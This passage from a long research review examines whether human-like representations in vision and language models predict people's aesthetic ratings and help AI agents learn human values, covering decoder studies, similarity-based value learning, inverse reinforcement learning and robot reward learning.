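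Training with category labels made almost no difference. Networks trained with labels had an average correlation of 0.685 with people's ratings, compared with 0.688 for networks trained on the same pictures without them. The decoders may still be picking up only categories such as weapons, insects and babies, because a network can learn to group insects together without labels.

CLIP's lead is harder to interpret. Its training captions probably included many like "a picture of a beautiful sunset", so it may have had some training on feelings. It had also learned from 400 million pictures. For a fairer test, the researchers compared models trained on the same 15 million pictures. Training on captions alone gave little or no advantage over training on pictures alone, but training on both together did better than either. The best CLIP model was still well ahead of these models, so much of its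 lead may come from the amount and variety of its data.

Captions seem to lose much of what makes a picture beautiful. In an earlier preprint, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) had programs caption the OASIS photographs and then decoded beauty from language models' representations of the captions. The best combination explained 59.9 per cent of the explainable variance, compared with 82.7 per cent for CLIP's features of the photographs themselves. Better captions might narrow that gap.

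### Individual taste, art and faces

These scores are for predicting ratings averaged across many people. When Conwell and colleagues fitted decoders to one person's ratings at a time, the mean correlation was 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, the correlations for individuals ranged from −0.08 to 0.67.

Part of the drop is probably noise. Each person had rated only about 224 pictures, and a single rating is less reliable than an average. People whose beauty ratings were closer to the group's were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.679. It is hard to tell whether this is because the features suit common tastes better than unusual ones, or because some people rated carelessly, which would make their ratings both unusual and hard to predict.

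For some judgments, people agree little with one another, so there is little agreement to predict. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026) reports that users agreed with one another 38.66 per cent of the time on which layouts of network diagrams they preferred. A vision model agreed with users 36.82 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did.

Ratings of art were much harder to predict than ratings of landscapes. The average correlation was 0.451 for artworks in the Vessel set and 0.756 for landscapes in OASIS. People also disagree more about art, which may explain most of the difference. In the Vessel set, one person's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's at 0.275 for artworks and 0.575 for landscapes.

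Faces were the most predictable pictures, at 0.884. But when the decoder fitted to faces was tested on the OASIS photographs, the correlation was 0.055, barely better than guessing. Decoders fitted to landscapes in one set and tested on landscapes in the other reached 0.45 to 0.47, and a landscape decoder averaged 0.311 across all the kinds of picture in OASIS.

It makes sense that weights for telling attractive faces from plain ones are unrelated to what makes a beach or a dog appealing. But this means that even a very accurate decoder may have found a direction in the model's features that works only for faces, rather than a general direction for beauty, and testing it on other faces would not reveal this. Anyone who fits a score to votes on one range of pictures and then uses it on another takes the same risk.

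### Weighted features in the brain

In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) propose that the brain computes how much someone likes a picture roughly as a weighted sum of the picture's features. They scanned six people over four days while each rated 1,000 paintings from 0 to 3.

Their model breaks a painting down into simple features, such as average hue and contrast, and more abstract ones, such as how concrete or dynamic it is. A computer measured the simple features, and 13 people with experience of art rated the abstract ones. The model then predicts liking as

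liking = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

with the same features for everyone but separate weights for each person. It predicted the ratings of all six. So did VGG16, an object-recognition network that the researchers had trained further on people's ratings of art, with similar accuracy. Nobody had given that network the features in the formula, but the researchers could decode them from its layers. Some simple ones, such as hue, faded in deeper layers, while abstract ones such as concreteness became easier to decode.

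The brain scans were consistent with this account. Activity tracked simple features in earlier visual areas, abstract features in later ones, and both kinds in regions of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex. In all six people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to the value of food, smells and music, tracked how much they liked the painting. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that this region combines the features into an overall value. This is plausible but unproven, because scans of this kind can't establish causation.

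One abstract feature, whether a painting expresses a positive or negative emotion, was not among the best predictors of liking. The researchers give the example of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which expresses anguish but is highly valued by many people. A model could therefore decode this feature perfectly and still be wrong about which paintings people like.

If the account is right, a person and a vision model could share the features, but the person's taste lies in the weights placed on them. The human brain has a region that seems to apply its own weights, whereas an object-recognition network has no equivalent until researchers fit one to people's ratings.

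### Models that give ratings themselves

Researchers can also go beyond decoding and retrain the network to output a rating. *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) did this for four networks, with 313 pictures of spiders and related things such as cobwebs. People with a fear of spiders had rated how frightening each picture was from 0 to 100. The study tested the networks on new pictures and against ratings from people whose answers were not used in training.

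The best single network missed the average rating by 9.78 points, compared with about 15 for guessing the overall average every time. It explained 61 per cent of the variance, and a combination of several training runs explained 66 per cent. The ceiling was about 97 per cent, and disagreement among raters can't account for a gap that large. The errors were biggest for the most and least frightening pictures, which were rare in the data, and for unusual ones such as a golden spider worn as jewellery.

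Pegler and colleagues then searched for images that maximised the fear scores of two of the networks. The images made with a ResNet mostly looked spidery, and an ordinary ResNet classified 84 per cent of them as spiders. It classified only 13 per cent of those made with a ConvNeXt as spiders, and people could make little sense of their iridescent patterns. Yet the ConvNeXt had been among the most accurate networks on real pictures. The classifier may have favoured the ResNet's images because it was a ResNet itself, and nobody measured how frightening people found the images. Still, a network's accuracy on photographs evidently didn't reveal what its high-scoring images would look like. The evidence on aesthetic scores is similarly mixed. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (2017), small changes to a picture could shift its score, but in *Beautification of images by generative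 adversarial networks*, people tended to prefer the pictures that a generator had altered to score higher.

With models that handle language, researchers can simply ask for a rating. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, showed 347 photographs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025. They compared the answers with those of 511 people. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average ratings of beauty followed the line

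models' rating = 0.97 × people's rating + 1.36

so a photograph that people gave a 5 would get about 6.2. Apart from this generosity, the models' average was closer to the human average than individual people were.

The models' answers also linked beauty to joy and satisfaction, and its absence to disgust, much as people's did. Unlike people's answers, they tied awe closely to beauty. The largest difference was in bodily sensations. People who found a photograph more beautiful reported stronger sensations in the upper abdomen, but most of the models' answers showed no such link and instead described weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

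The models have no abdomen, so it's unclear what an accurate answer from them would be. Abe and colleagues mention that developers have trained some models not to imply that they have bodies or feelings, which could have shaped the answers. People also clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Still, the result shows that ratings can match on average even when the reported experiences behind them differ.

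The ratings also depend on the model. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 17 models rated the OASIS photographs, either with no age specified or in the role of a young, middle-aged or older person. Switching models changed the ratings more than switching ages did (an average distance of 23.8 versus 15.1). With no age specified, the valence ratings of 13 of the 17 models were closest to those they gave in the middle-aged role, and no model's were closest to those it gave in the older role. The models may therefore approximate the ratings of a particular kind of person rather than those of people in general.

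### Readable is not the same as used

A made-up example shows where the valuing comes from in a linear decoder. Suppose one activation in a network measures how much open sky a picture shows, and another measures how much rust. A decoder fitted to most people's ratings might come out as

beauty = 4 + 2 × sky − 1 × rust

Now suppose researchers refit the weights to the ratings of people who love derelict factories. The weight on rust becomes +1, and the predictions may be just as accurate. The network still represents sky and rust the same way. The difference between loving rust and hating it is entirely in the weight on rust, which the researchers estimated from the ratings.

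Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues call the reasoning behind their decoders "representational sufficiency". If a weighted sum of the features predicts people's ratings, then the features are sufficient for the prediction, and the brain need not do anything more complicated to produce a sense of beauty. This is a claim about what information the features contain, and it doesn't imply that the network arrives at that information as people do, let alone that it prefers one picture to another.

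A good fit is also weak evidence that a model resembles people. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this with simulated participants in the odd-one-out task. Each simulation used the features of one network, reweighted to mimic human answers. The researchers then compared how well that network and its rivals predicted the simulated answers. Even with millions of answers, the network used to generate them was the best predictor less than 80 per cent of the time. Freely fitted weights make different models look more alike than they are. The same could easily happen with ratings of beauty, where the data are much scarcer.

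*Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on fitted weights. It tests whether pictures that CLIP represents as similar also have similar ratings. The measure, Moran's I, is near 1 if these pictures have similar ratings and near 0 if ratings are scattered at random. For OASIS, it was 0.700 for valence and 0.740 for arousal. For pictures of buildings and streets, it was 0.815 for valence but much lower for arousal. CLIP therefore groups pictures partly by how they make people feel, although the pattern varies with what the pictures show. But, as with the reversed honesty scale, this grouping doesn't show which pictures are better.

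A model may not use information that researchers can decode from it, so they have to intervene on its activations to find out. They can remove the relevant activations and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse, which tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Or they can add to the activations along the decoded direction and see whether the behaviour changes, which tests whether the direction can influence it.

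Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles pictures and text, that was associated with fear in emotional scenes. None of those scenes showed damaged buildings. The model then judged photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes, 37 of them unsafe. It flagged 27.0 per cent of the unsafe buildings without intervention, 75.7 per cent with the fear direction added, and none with it subtracted. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect.

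The model had not become better at recognizing damage. Zhou measured this with

d′ = z(share of unsafe buildings flagged) − z(share of other buildings flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means a better separation of unsafe buildings from the rest, and it fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The reported figures imply that the model now wrongly flagged about 10 of the 28 other buildings, up from none. It had become readier to call any building unsafe.

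So adding to a direction associated with fear can change the model's decision about something else. A decoder can't show such an effect, but the test covered only 65 buildings and doesn't show whether the model relies on the direction without this intervention. The individual neurons that the model needed to recognize emotions contributed nothing to the effect on buildings.

Conwell and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their networks, and it would have little point for most of them. An object classifier outputs a label, and no choice between pleasant and unpleasant outcomes depends on that label.

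### The missing direct test

None of this establishes that more human-like features better predict what people value. Testing that would require scoring many models on agreement with human similarity judgments or robustness to adversarial attacks, then checking whether the higher-scoring models also predict feelings or preferences more accurately. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest study is *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023). In its reward task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two THINGS photographs and then saw how many points each was worth. For each participant, the points depended on one property of the object, either how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related it was, and the participant had to work out which. The researchers fitted a linear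 model to each of 86 networks' features, based only on the pictures and points from earlier rounds, and used its estimates to predict the participant's next choice. In a similar task, 91 people learned to sort pictures into two categories.

CLIP models predicted people's choices best in both tasks. Demircan and colleagues then tested networks that earlier researchers had made more human-like by three methods. One trains a network to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and the other two use human similarity judgments. No method consistently improved the predictions, and DreamSim, one of the two that use similarity judgments, made them worse.

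Across the models, success at predicting people's choices had a correlation of 0.54 with odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. Some correlation was almost guaranteed, because the points participants could earn were based on dimensions that Hebart's team had derived from those same odd-one-out judgments. The correlation was 0.35 with an independent set of similarity judgments and −0.48 with reliance on the same parts of a picture as people, and there was none with fine-grained similarity, so the answer again depends on which kind of human likeness one measures. The study can't settle the matter for values, because participants were trying to earn points that the experimenters had assigned, and they could learn that metal objects earned many points without liking those objects.

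*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that when people chose between two pictures generated from the same prompt, vision models' features of the preferred picture matched language models' features of the caption more closely than features of the other picture did. This result measures agreement between two kinds of model, so it doesn't show whether either is close to people.

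Existing models provide only weak evidence of a link. Those trained on captioned pictures predict both similarity judgments and ratings of feeling well, but they also tend to be trained on more pictures, and more varied ones, which could explain both results. A cleaner comparison would change one thing at a time. For example, researchers could fit the same decoder to OASIS ratings using features from an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, or from DINOv2 before and after AligNet.

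The results could go either way. Adversarial training might remove fine patterns that mislead a decoder, or it might remove detail that affects how a picture makes people feel. Training on similarity judgments could also make predictions worse. Asked to pick the odd one out from a sleeping puppy, a snarling dog and a teapot, nearly everyone would pick the teapot. A model that learned from such answers to place the two dogs close together would be more human-like by that measure, but it might lose some of the difference between a picture people love and one that frightens them.

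## Learning human values on top of human-like representations

A single penalty for stealing candy can teach Wynn and colleagues' household robot to avoid other harmful acts, but only if the robot groups actions the way its owner does. Otherwise, it would apply the owner's disapproval to the wrong actions.

This argument is closely related to Sucholutsky and Griffiths's noisy-channel argument about the alchemist. Wynn and colleagues worked it out mathematically for values and then tested it on their written descriptions of actions.

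### Two known actions and a new one

Their analysis uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the score of a new case from the scores of known cases and a table of similarities. Suppose a person has given two actions the scores y₀ and y₁, and we want to predict the score of a new action. Let s be the similarity of each action to itself (its variance), c_p the similarity between the two scored actions, and c_g the similarity of the new action to each of them.

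The method gives the old actions weights, a₀ and a₁. To score any action, it multiplies the action's similarity to each old action by that action's weight and adds up the results. The weights have to reproduce the scores that are already known:

s × a₀ + c_p × a₁ = y₀

c_p × a₀ + s × a₁ = y₁

Adding the two equations gives (s + c_p)(a₀ + a₁) = y₀ + y₁. The new action's score is c_g(a₀ + a₁), so

prediction = c_g (y₀ + y₁) / (s + c_p)

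The similarity between the old actions appears in the denominator because two very similar actions are partly the same piece of evidence.

Suppose the scores run from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral, and the old actions scored −2 and −1. With s = 1, c_p = 0.2 and c_g = 0.6, the learner predicts a score of 0.6 × (−3) / 1.2 = −1.5 for the new action. A learner that represents the new action as quite unlike the old ones, with c_g = 0.1, predicts −0.25, a score that indicates little harm.

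This learner is also less certain. The variance of the prediction is s − 2c_g² / (s + c_p), which is 0.4 with c_g = 0.6 and 0.98 with c_g = 0.1. The uncertainty affects safety if the learner uses Thompson sampling, a common way of balancing new options against familiar ones. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible score for each available action and takes the action with the highest draw. The draw for the new action is above zero about 1 per cent of the time with c_g = 0.6 and about 40 per cent of the time with c_g = 0.1. The learner with c_g = 0.1 will therefore often try the harmful action and only then learn that it is harmful.

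In this example, errors in c_p affect the prediction less than errors in c_g. Raising c_p by 0.5, to 0.7, changes the prediction by 0.44, from −1.5 to −1.06, while the error of 0.5 in c_g changed it by 1.25. The prediction here depends most on whether the learner connects new actions to old ones as people do.

With n old actions, each with a variance of 1, the same steps give c_g × (sum of the scores) / (1 + (n − 1)c_p). Wynn and colleagues conclude that errors in c_g still harm the prediction more than equal errors in c_p. However, their general formula doesn't reduce to their own result for two actions, and the corrected formula allows exceptions. With 25 old actions, c_p = 0.25 and c_g = 0.4, a small error in c_p changes the prediction about 1.4 times as much as the same error in c_g. This can happen when the new action is clearly more like the old ones than they are like one another.

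The analysis also relates these errors to the usual alignment score, the correlation ρ between a learner's similarities and a person's. If both sets of similarities have the same mean and standard deviation σ, the typical gap between them is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.9 gives a gap of 0.45σ. A correlation of 0.4, roughly the highest that Wynn and colleagues found in a language model, gives a gap of 1.1σ, so a typical error is about as large as the variation in the similarities themselves.

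### A simulation with the answers built in

Wynn and colleagues first tested the idea on 50 simulated actions, each with a morality score between −3 and 3. In each round, an agent picks one of ten randomly selected actions and receives its score plus some noise. The agent has a fixed table of similarities between actions and learns only the scores.

The researchers computed the correct table from the morality scores, so actions with similar scores counted as similar. To make an agent less aligned, they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers before computing its table. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the agent's table and the correct one.

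They ran more than 2,300 experiments with three kinds of learner. Alignment correlated with average reward at 0.65 to 0.75 and with the number of immoral actions taken at −0.70 to −0.80. Better-aligned agents also settled on the best actions sooner. Below a certain level of alignment, agents did worse than a simple baseline that learned about each action separately, without using similarities between actions.

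The size of these correlations is not very informative. An agent with the correct table knows how close every pair of actions is in morality, so it needs only a few scores to work out the rest. Replacing part of the table with random numbers was bound to make the agent perform worse. People's actual similarity judgments might have much less to do with morality, so the argument had to be tested with people.

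### Fifty actions and ten values

For that test, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from the justice category of ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The actions include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride, and demanding an Oscar because of a Golden Globe win. Some are harmless, such as paying for a cup of coffee.

Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100, which gave more than 20 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated individual actions. Twenty of them rated how ethical each action was, and others rated nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The researchers call all ten qualities human values, although the ten include how difficult an action is and how much it would improve someone's popularity.

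The researchers took similarities from 20 language models. For the 16 embedding models, they measured distances between the embeddings of the descriptions. They asked the other four, which were GPT models, to rate how related two actions were. None of the models matched the human similarities very closely. GPT-4 had the highest rank correlation with them, at 0.396, and the lowest was 0.063.

A learning agent then used each model's similarities as its fixed table. The agent spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions, with people's average ratings as rewards. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The researchers counted actions rated below 50 as bad. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each model and each value, and correlated the results with the models' alignment to people.

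| Value | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
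| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, agents whose similarities between actions were more human-like earned more reward on actions they had never tried. As the theory predicts, this reward correlated most strongly with alignment on pairs of one old and one new action. For morality, the correlation was 0.77 for these pairs and 0.50 for pairs of old actions. The old-new pairs also had the higher correlation for the other eight values that showed a benefit.

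The results during learning are weaker, which is a problem because safe learning was a large part of the original motivation. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, the better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer severely bad ones. This fits with their higher average rewards and suggests that simply counting bad actions was a poor way to measure safety.

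The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations. With 20 data points, one for each model, a correlation of 0.13 would have a p-value of about 0.6, so they seem to have counted each run as a separate data point. Running the same model a hundred times provides a lot of evidence about that model but very little about models in general. Some of the 20 models are also closely related, including two pairs whose names differ only in a size or version number. The correlations between model averages might well be stronger than those in the table, because averaging reduces noise, but the evidence for a general rule would still come from only 20 models.

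Another experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers moved each model's similarities step by step towards the human ones, and every model's agent improved as they did so. Because only the similarities changed, the improvement can't be due to an unrelated difference between the models, such as size.

### Difficulty, text length and what people count as similar

For difficulty, the better-aligned models did worse on new actions. Wynn and colleagues describe this effect as not statistically significant, but the correlation they report, −0.24, is larger in magnitude than others they call significant. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for a shared human representation to help.

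One of their results counts against this. An agent that used the human similarities directly averaged 66 out of 100 for difficulty on new actions, compared with 43 for an agent that used an irrelevant set of similarities. So the human similarities do seem to contain information about difficulty. The comparison that failed was between language models whose alignment ranged only from 0.06 to 0.40, and within that range, becoming slightly more human-like may not help with every value.

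The irrelevant similarities came from a control experiment, in which two actions counted as similar if their descriptions had about the same number of characters. The researchers also tried text length as the reward. The table shows the average rewards.

| Similarities | Reward | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
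| Human | Text length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

Human similarities were much better for learning morality, and length similarities were better for learning length, at least on the actions the agent could try. On new actions, length similarities were unexpectedly worse even for predicting length. Wynn and colleagues found that this result depended heavily on which actions they held out, and that length similarities usually did at least as well as human ones. With 25 actions on each side, one unlucky split can apparently reverse a result that should be almost guaranteed.

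The control shows that similarities have to suit the value in question, but text length is a weak baseline. The control also doesn't explain why the human similarities work so well. Raters could consider wrongness when they judged how similar two actions were. For example, stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver both deprive someone of money, and both are wrong, so a rater could call them similar for either reason. If people's similarity ratings already contain some of their moral judgments, the experiment with people has a little of the simulation's circularity. Asking one group of raters to ignore right and wrong would help separate moral judgments from other kinds of similarity.

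This possibility matters for vision because photographs of objects such as knives and candelabras give people much less opportunity than descriptions of wrongdoing to express moral judgments through similarity. Matching people's similarity judgments on such photographs could therefore be less useful for learning values than matching them on descriptions of wrongdoing, even if the mathematics is the same.

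Collecting the human similarities also took more answers than asking people about the values directly. For these 50 actions, the similarity survey collected 28,000, while rating every action on all ten values took 10,000. Similarity judgments are only worth collecting if a model can extend them to actions that nobody has compared, or if many learners can reuse them.

The models that might do the extending may already have learned the values. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models, including GPT-4o, choose actions directly, after reading a list of earlier rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and none averaged more than three. Alignment to people correlated only weakly with reward (0.10) and with immoral actions (−0.16). The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, since such models have had extensive training on human preferences. They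 conclude that a harder test is needed, and today's stronger models increase that need.

A harder test would also need more varied raters and actions. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, and the agents learned their average ratings, so the study can't show whether a shared representation helps when people disagree. The agents also chose from a fixed list of ordinary actions, so they couldn't compose a new action to get a high predicted score, as an optimizer does with a reward model.

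### How trained values spread inside a model

The agent in these experiments could generalize only along the similarities it was given, but a neural network in training can generalize in other ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how training a language model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They cite earlier work in which models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

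They drew 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic, the maker of the model Claude, wrote to describe how Claude should behave. They then trained four open models, on one value at a time, and tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the average score for following some other value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the effect is

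(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap.

The researchers then checked which measure of similarity between values, computed before this training, best predicted its effects. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures used the model's own activations on examples of behaviour that follows or violates a value, and reached 0.45. No symmetrical measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

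This supports the general idea that learned values spread along similarities in a representation, but it also shows that the similarities have to be ones the network uses. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of descriptions with an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which is also one of the 20 models that supplied similarities to Wynn and colleagues' agents. Its similarities determined how an agent generalized in Wynn and colleagues' study, but were almost no help in predicting how a language model would in Liu and colleagues'.

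The study didn't compare the models' similarities with people's. The four models agreed closely about which values are similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, but they could all be grouping values in the same inhuman way. We don't yet know whether a model with more human-like similarities would spread its values in ways that people find more sensible.

### What the other person had noticed

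With inverse reinforcement learning, a learner can also infer values by watching someone act and working out which rewards would make those actions a good choice. This requires an assumption about how the person understands the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realizing what it is. An observer who assumes the person knows it is a bike lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

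In a more realistic example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the restaurant, and a naive observer concludes that she prefers it.

The standard method estimates how probable each possible reward R is, given the path ζ that the person took. Rane and colleagues add the person's own simplified picture of how the world works, T̃, and estimate both together:

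P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Alice may then have gone to the restaurant because she likes fast food, or because she likes the bakery but thinks she can't get in. Other trips, on which the bakery is in plain view, can show which explanation is right.

They also give an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

loss ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

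Here T is how the world really works, |R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty, and γ, a number below 1, is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. The mismatch is at most 2, a value it reaches when someone believes an open door is locked. With γ = 0.9, that makes the limit 180|R|max. But rewards over an endless future then add up to between −10|R|max and 10|R|max, so no two plans can differ by more than 20|R|max. The formula correctly identifies what makes the problem worse, but we can't use it to tell how bad the error will be in an example like Alice's.

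Rane and colleagues demonstrated the error in small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, where some walls have gaps that a simulated person may or may not notice. In the hardest case, the person prefers pink but doesn't notice the gaps, so they reach pink in one maze out of three and settle for yellow in the other two. The standard method concluded with confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that they preferred pink.

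A hundred people watched the same paths. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99 per cent of them identified the preferred goal, and in the hardest case 70 per cent did. Their answers had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The 70 per cent result is better evidence, because the standard method got that case wrong. The joint method also had a large advantage that it wouldn't have outside the laboratory, because the researchers had specified in advance that people might differ only in whether they noticed the gaps.

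In the position paper *Concept Alignment* (2024), some of the same researchers argue more broadly that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The mazes support a slightly different claim, that for inferring values from behaviour, a good model of how people see the world may be more useful than seeing it as they do. The successful observer knows about the unlocked building and knows that Alice doesn't, so it doesn't share her concepts. A robot that simply copied her representation would understand her preference, but it couldn't show her the way to the bakery.

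### Asking people which robot movements are alike

Researchers in robotics have turned the argument into a training method. A robot that learns a reward directly from people's preferences has to learn which features matter and how much each one counts from the same few answers. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) separates the two tasks. In its example, the owner of a coffee-carrying robot may want the mug kept away from the laptop one day, to avoid spills, and close to it another day, when the mug holds only an espresso and the owner wants the rest of the table clear. Distance from the laptop matters on both days, even though the preference changes.

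To find such features, they show people three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. This is the odd-one-out task again, with movements in place of photographs. A network then learns to turn each movement into a point in space by minimizing

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α)

where A and P are the two similar movements, N is the other one, and d is the squared distance between two points. The loss falls to zero once N is farther from A than P is, by at least the margin α. Only then does the robot learn a particular person's reward from choices between pairs of movements, using the same σ formula as other reward models.

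In simulation, the researchers knew which four features mattered, such as the height above the table and whether the robot held the cup upright. With 1,000 similarity answers, this method recovered those features better than the alternatives, including networks trained on the same number of preference answers, and the rewards learned on top of it predicted new preferences more accurately. With only 100 answers in the more complex simulation, the method did no better than a network with random weights. That random network often outperformed the ones trained on preferences, which again suggests that the wrong representation can be worse than an arbitrary one.

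Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. The representation trained on their answers predicted the important features about twice as well as a random one. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, including those of people whose answers weren't used in training, but the improvement in preference predictions was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues had told the participants which two features to think about, which they admit almost "engineered" the participants' representation. The robot's inputs were positions and angles, so the study doesn't involve vision.

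### Robots that learn from video

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to images in a method called RAPL. They took a ResNet-18 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and retrained only its last layer on 150 comparisons, each involving three videos. To compute the reward, RAPL compares a video of the robot with one of someone doing the task well. It uses optimal transport to match the frames of the two videos so that the total difference between the features of matched frames is as small as possible. The robot gets a higher reward when that total is smaller.

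In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with RAPL's reward, roughly as often as with the true reward, and no more than about 10 per cent of the time with any other learned reward. With only 25 comparisons, RAPL reached about 45 per cent. The table shows the rank correlation between the true reward and several learned ones, including a test in which the robot arm differed from the one in the training videos.

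| Reward | Same arm | Different arm | Same arm, cluttered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Direct prediction from the same comparisons | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Frame matching with the original ImageNet network | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Frame matching with R3M, trained on first-person video | 0.03 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

Heat maps suggested that direct prediction did badly because its network relied on the robot arm and the background, whereas RAPL's relied mostly on the objects and the goal. Doubling the comparisons for direct prediction to 300 helped, but RAPL still did much better. The test slightly favored RAPL, because it also used ten demonstrations of the task to compute its reward, while direct prediction didn't need any. In a simpler, two-dimensional simulation, direct prediction was competitive with RAPL.

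A computer program had supplied all of these comparisons. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work with a real robot arm and a human user. The user's 20 rankings for each task trained the RAPL reward, which then ranked 200 more examples automatically, and the researchers used those to retrain the robot. The user wanted it to pick up a cup and a fork by their handles, and a bag of crisps by the edge to avoid crushing them. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the user approved of what the robot did.

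| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 20 rankings | Direct prediction, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On average, RAPL did as well as the 100 rankings made by hand, with a fifth of the human effort. This is useful because collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. But a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, so the table can't show that RAPL was better than the hand-made rankings for the cup or the bag.

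These are the most direct results on learning values from pixels, but they don't show that human-like vision helps. RAPL, Tian and colleagues' method, learns from rankings by preference. It treats two videos as similar if the user likes them about equally, so a clean grip on a cup should end up close to another clean grip and far from a dirty one. Bobu and colleagues tried to keep their similarity questions free of any particular preference, whereas RAPL puts the preference into the representation from the start. RAPL's success shows that a few preference judgments can accomplish more when they shape the features and a demonstration supplies the rest.

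The comparison with the unmodified networks is more informative about perception. The original ImageNet network could recognize objects, and R3M had learned from many hours of video of people using their hands, but neither produced a reward that followed the user's preferences, even with the same demonstrations and matching procedure. However, Tian and colleagues did not choose these networks for their similarity to human perception. One could test whether that similarity helps by running the same procedure on DINOv2 before and after AligNet, with the same 20 rankings, and comparing how many crisps the robot crushes.

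## Measuring value representations inside language models

Tian and colleagues judged their robot's representation by its results, such as whether the robot picked up a cup the way its user wanted. With language models, researchers can also look for values in the activations. They compare patterns of similarity, fit weighted sums to activations, and change activations to see what happens, much as they do with vision models.

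A value isn't a single input that researchers can run through a model, as a photograph is. They usually collect sentences that show the value and sentences that show its opposite, then subtract the average activations:

v = average over sentences that follow the value − average over sentences that violate it

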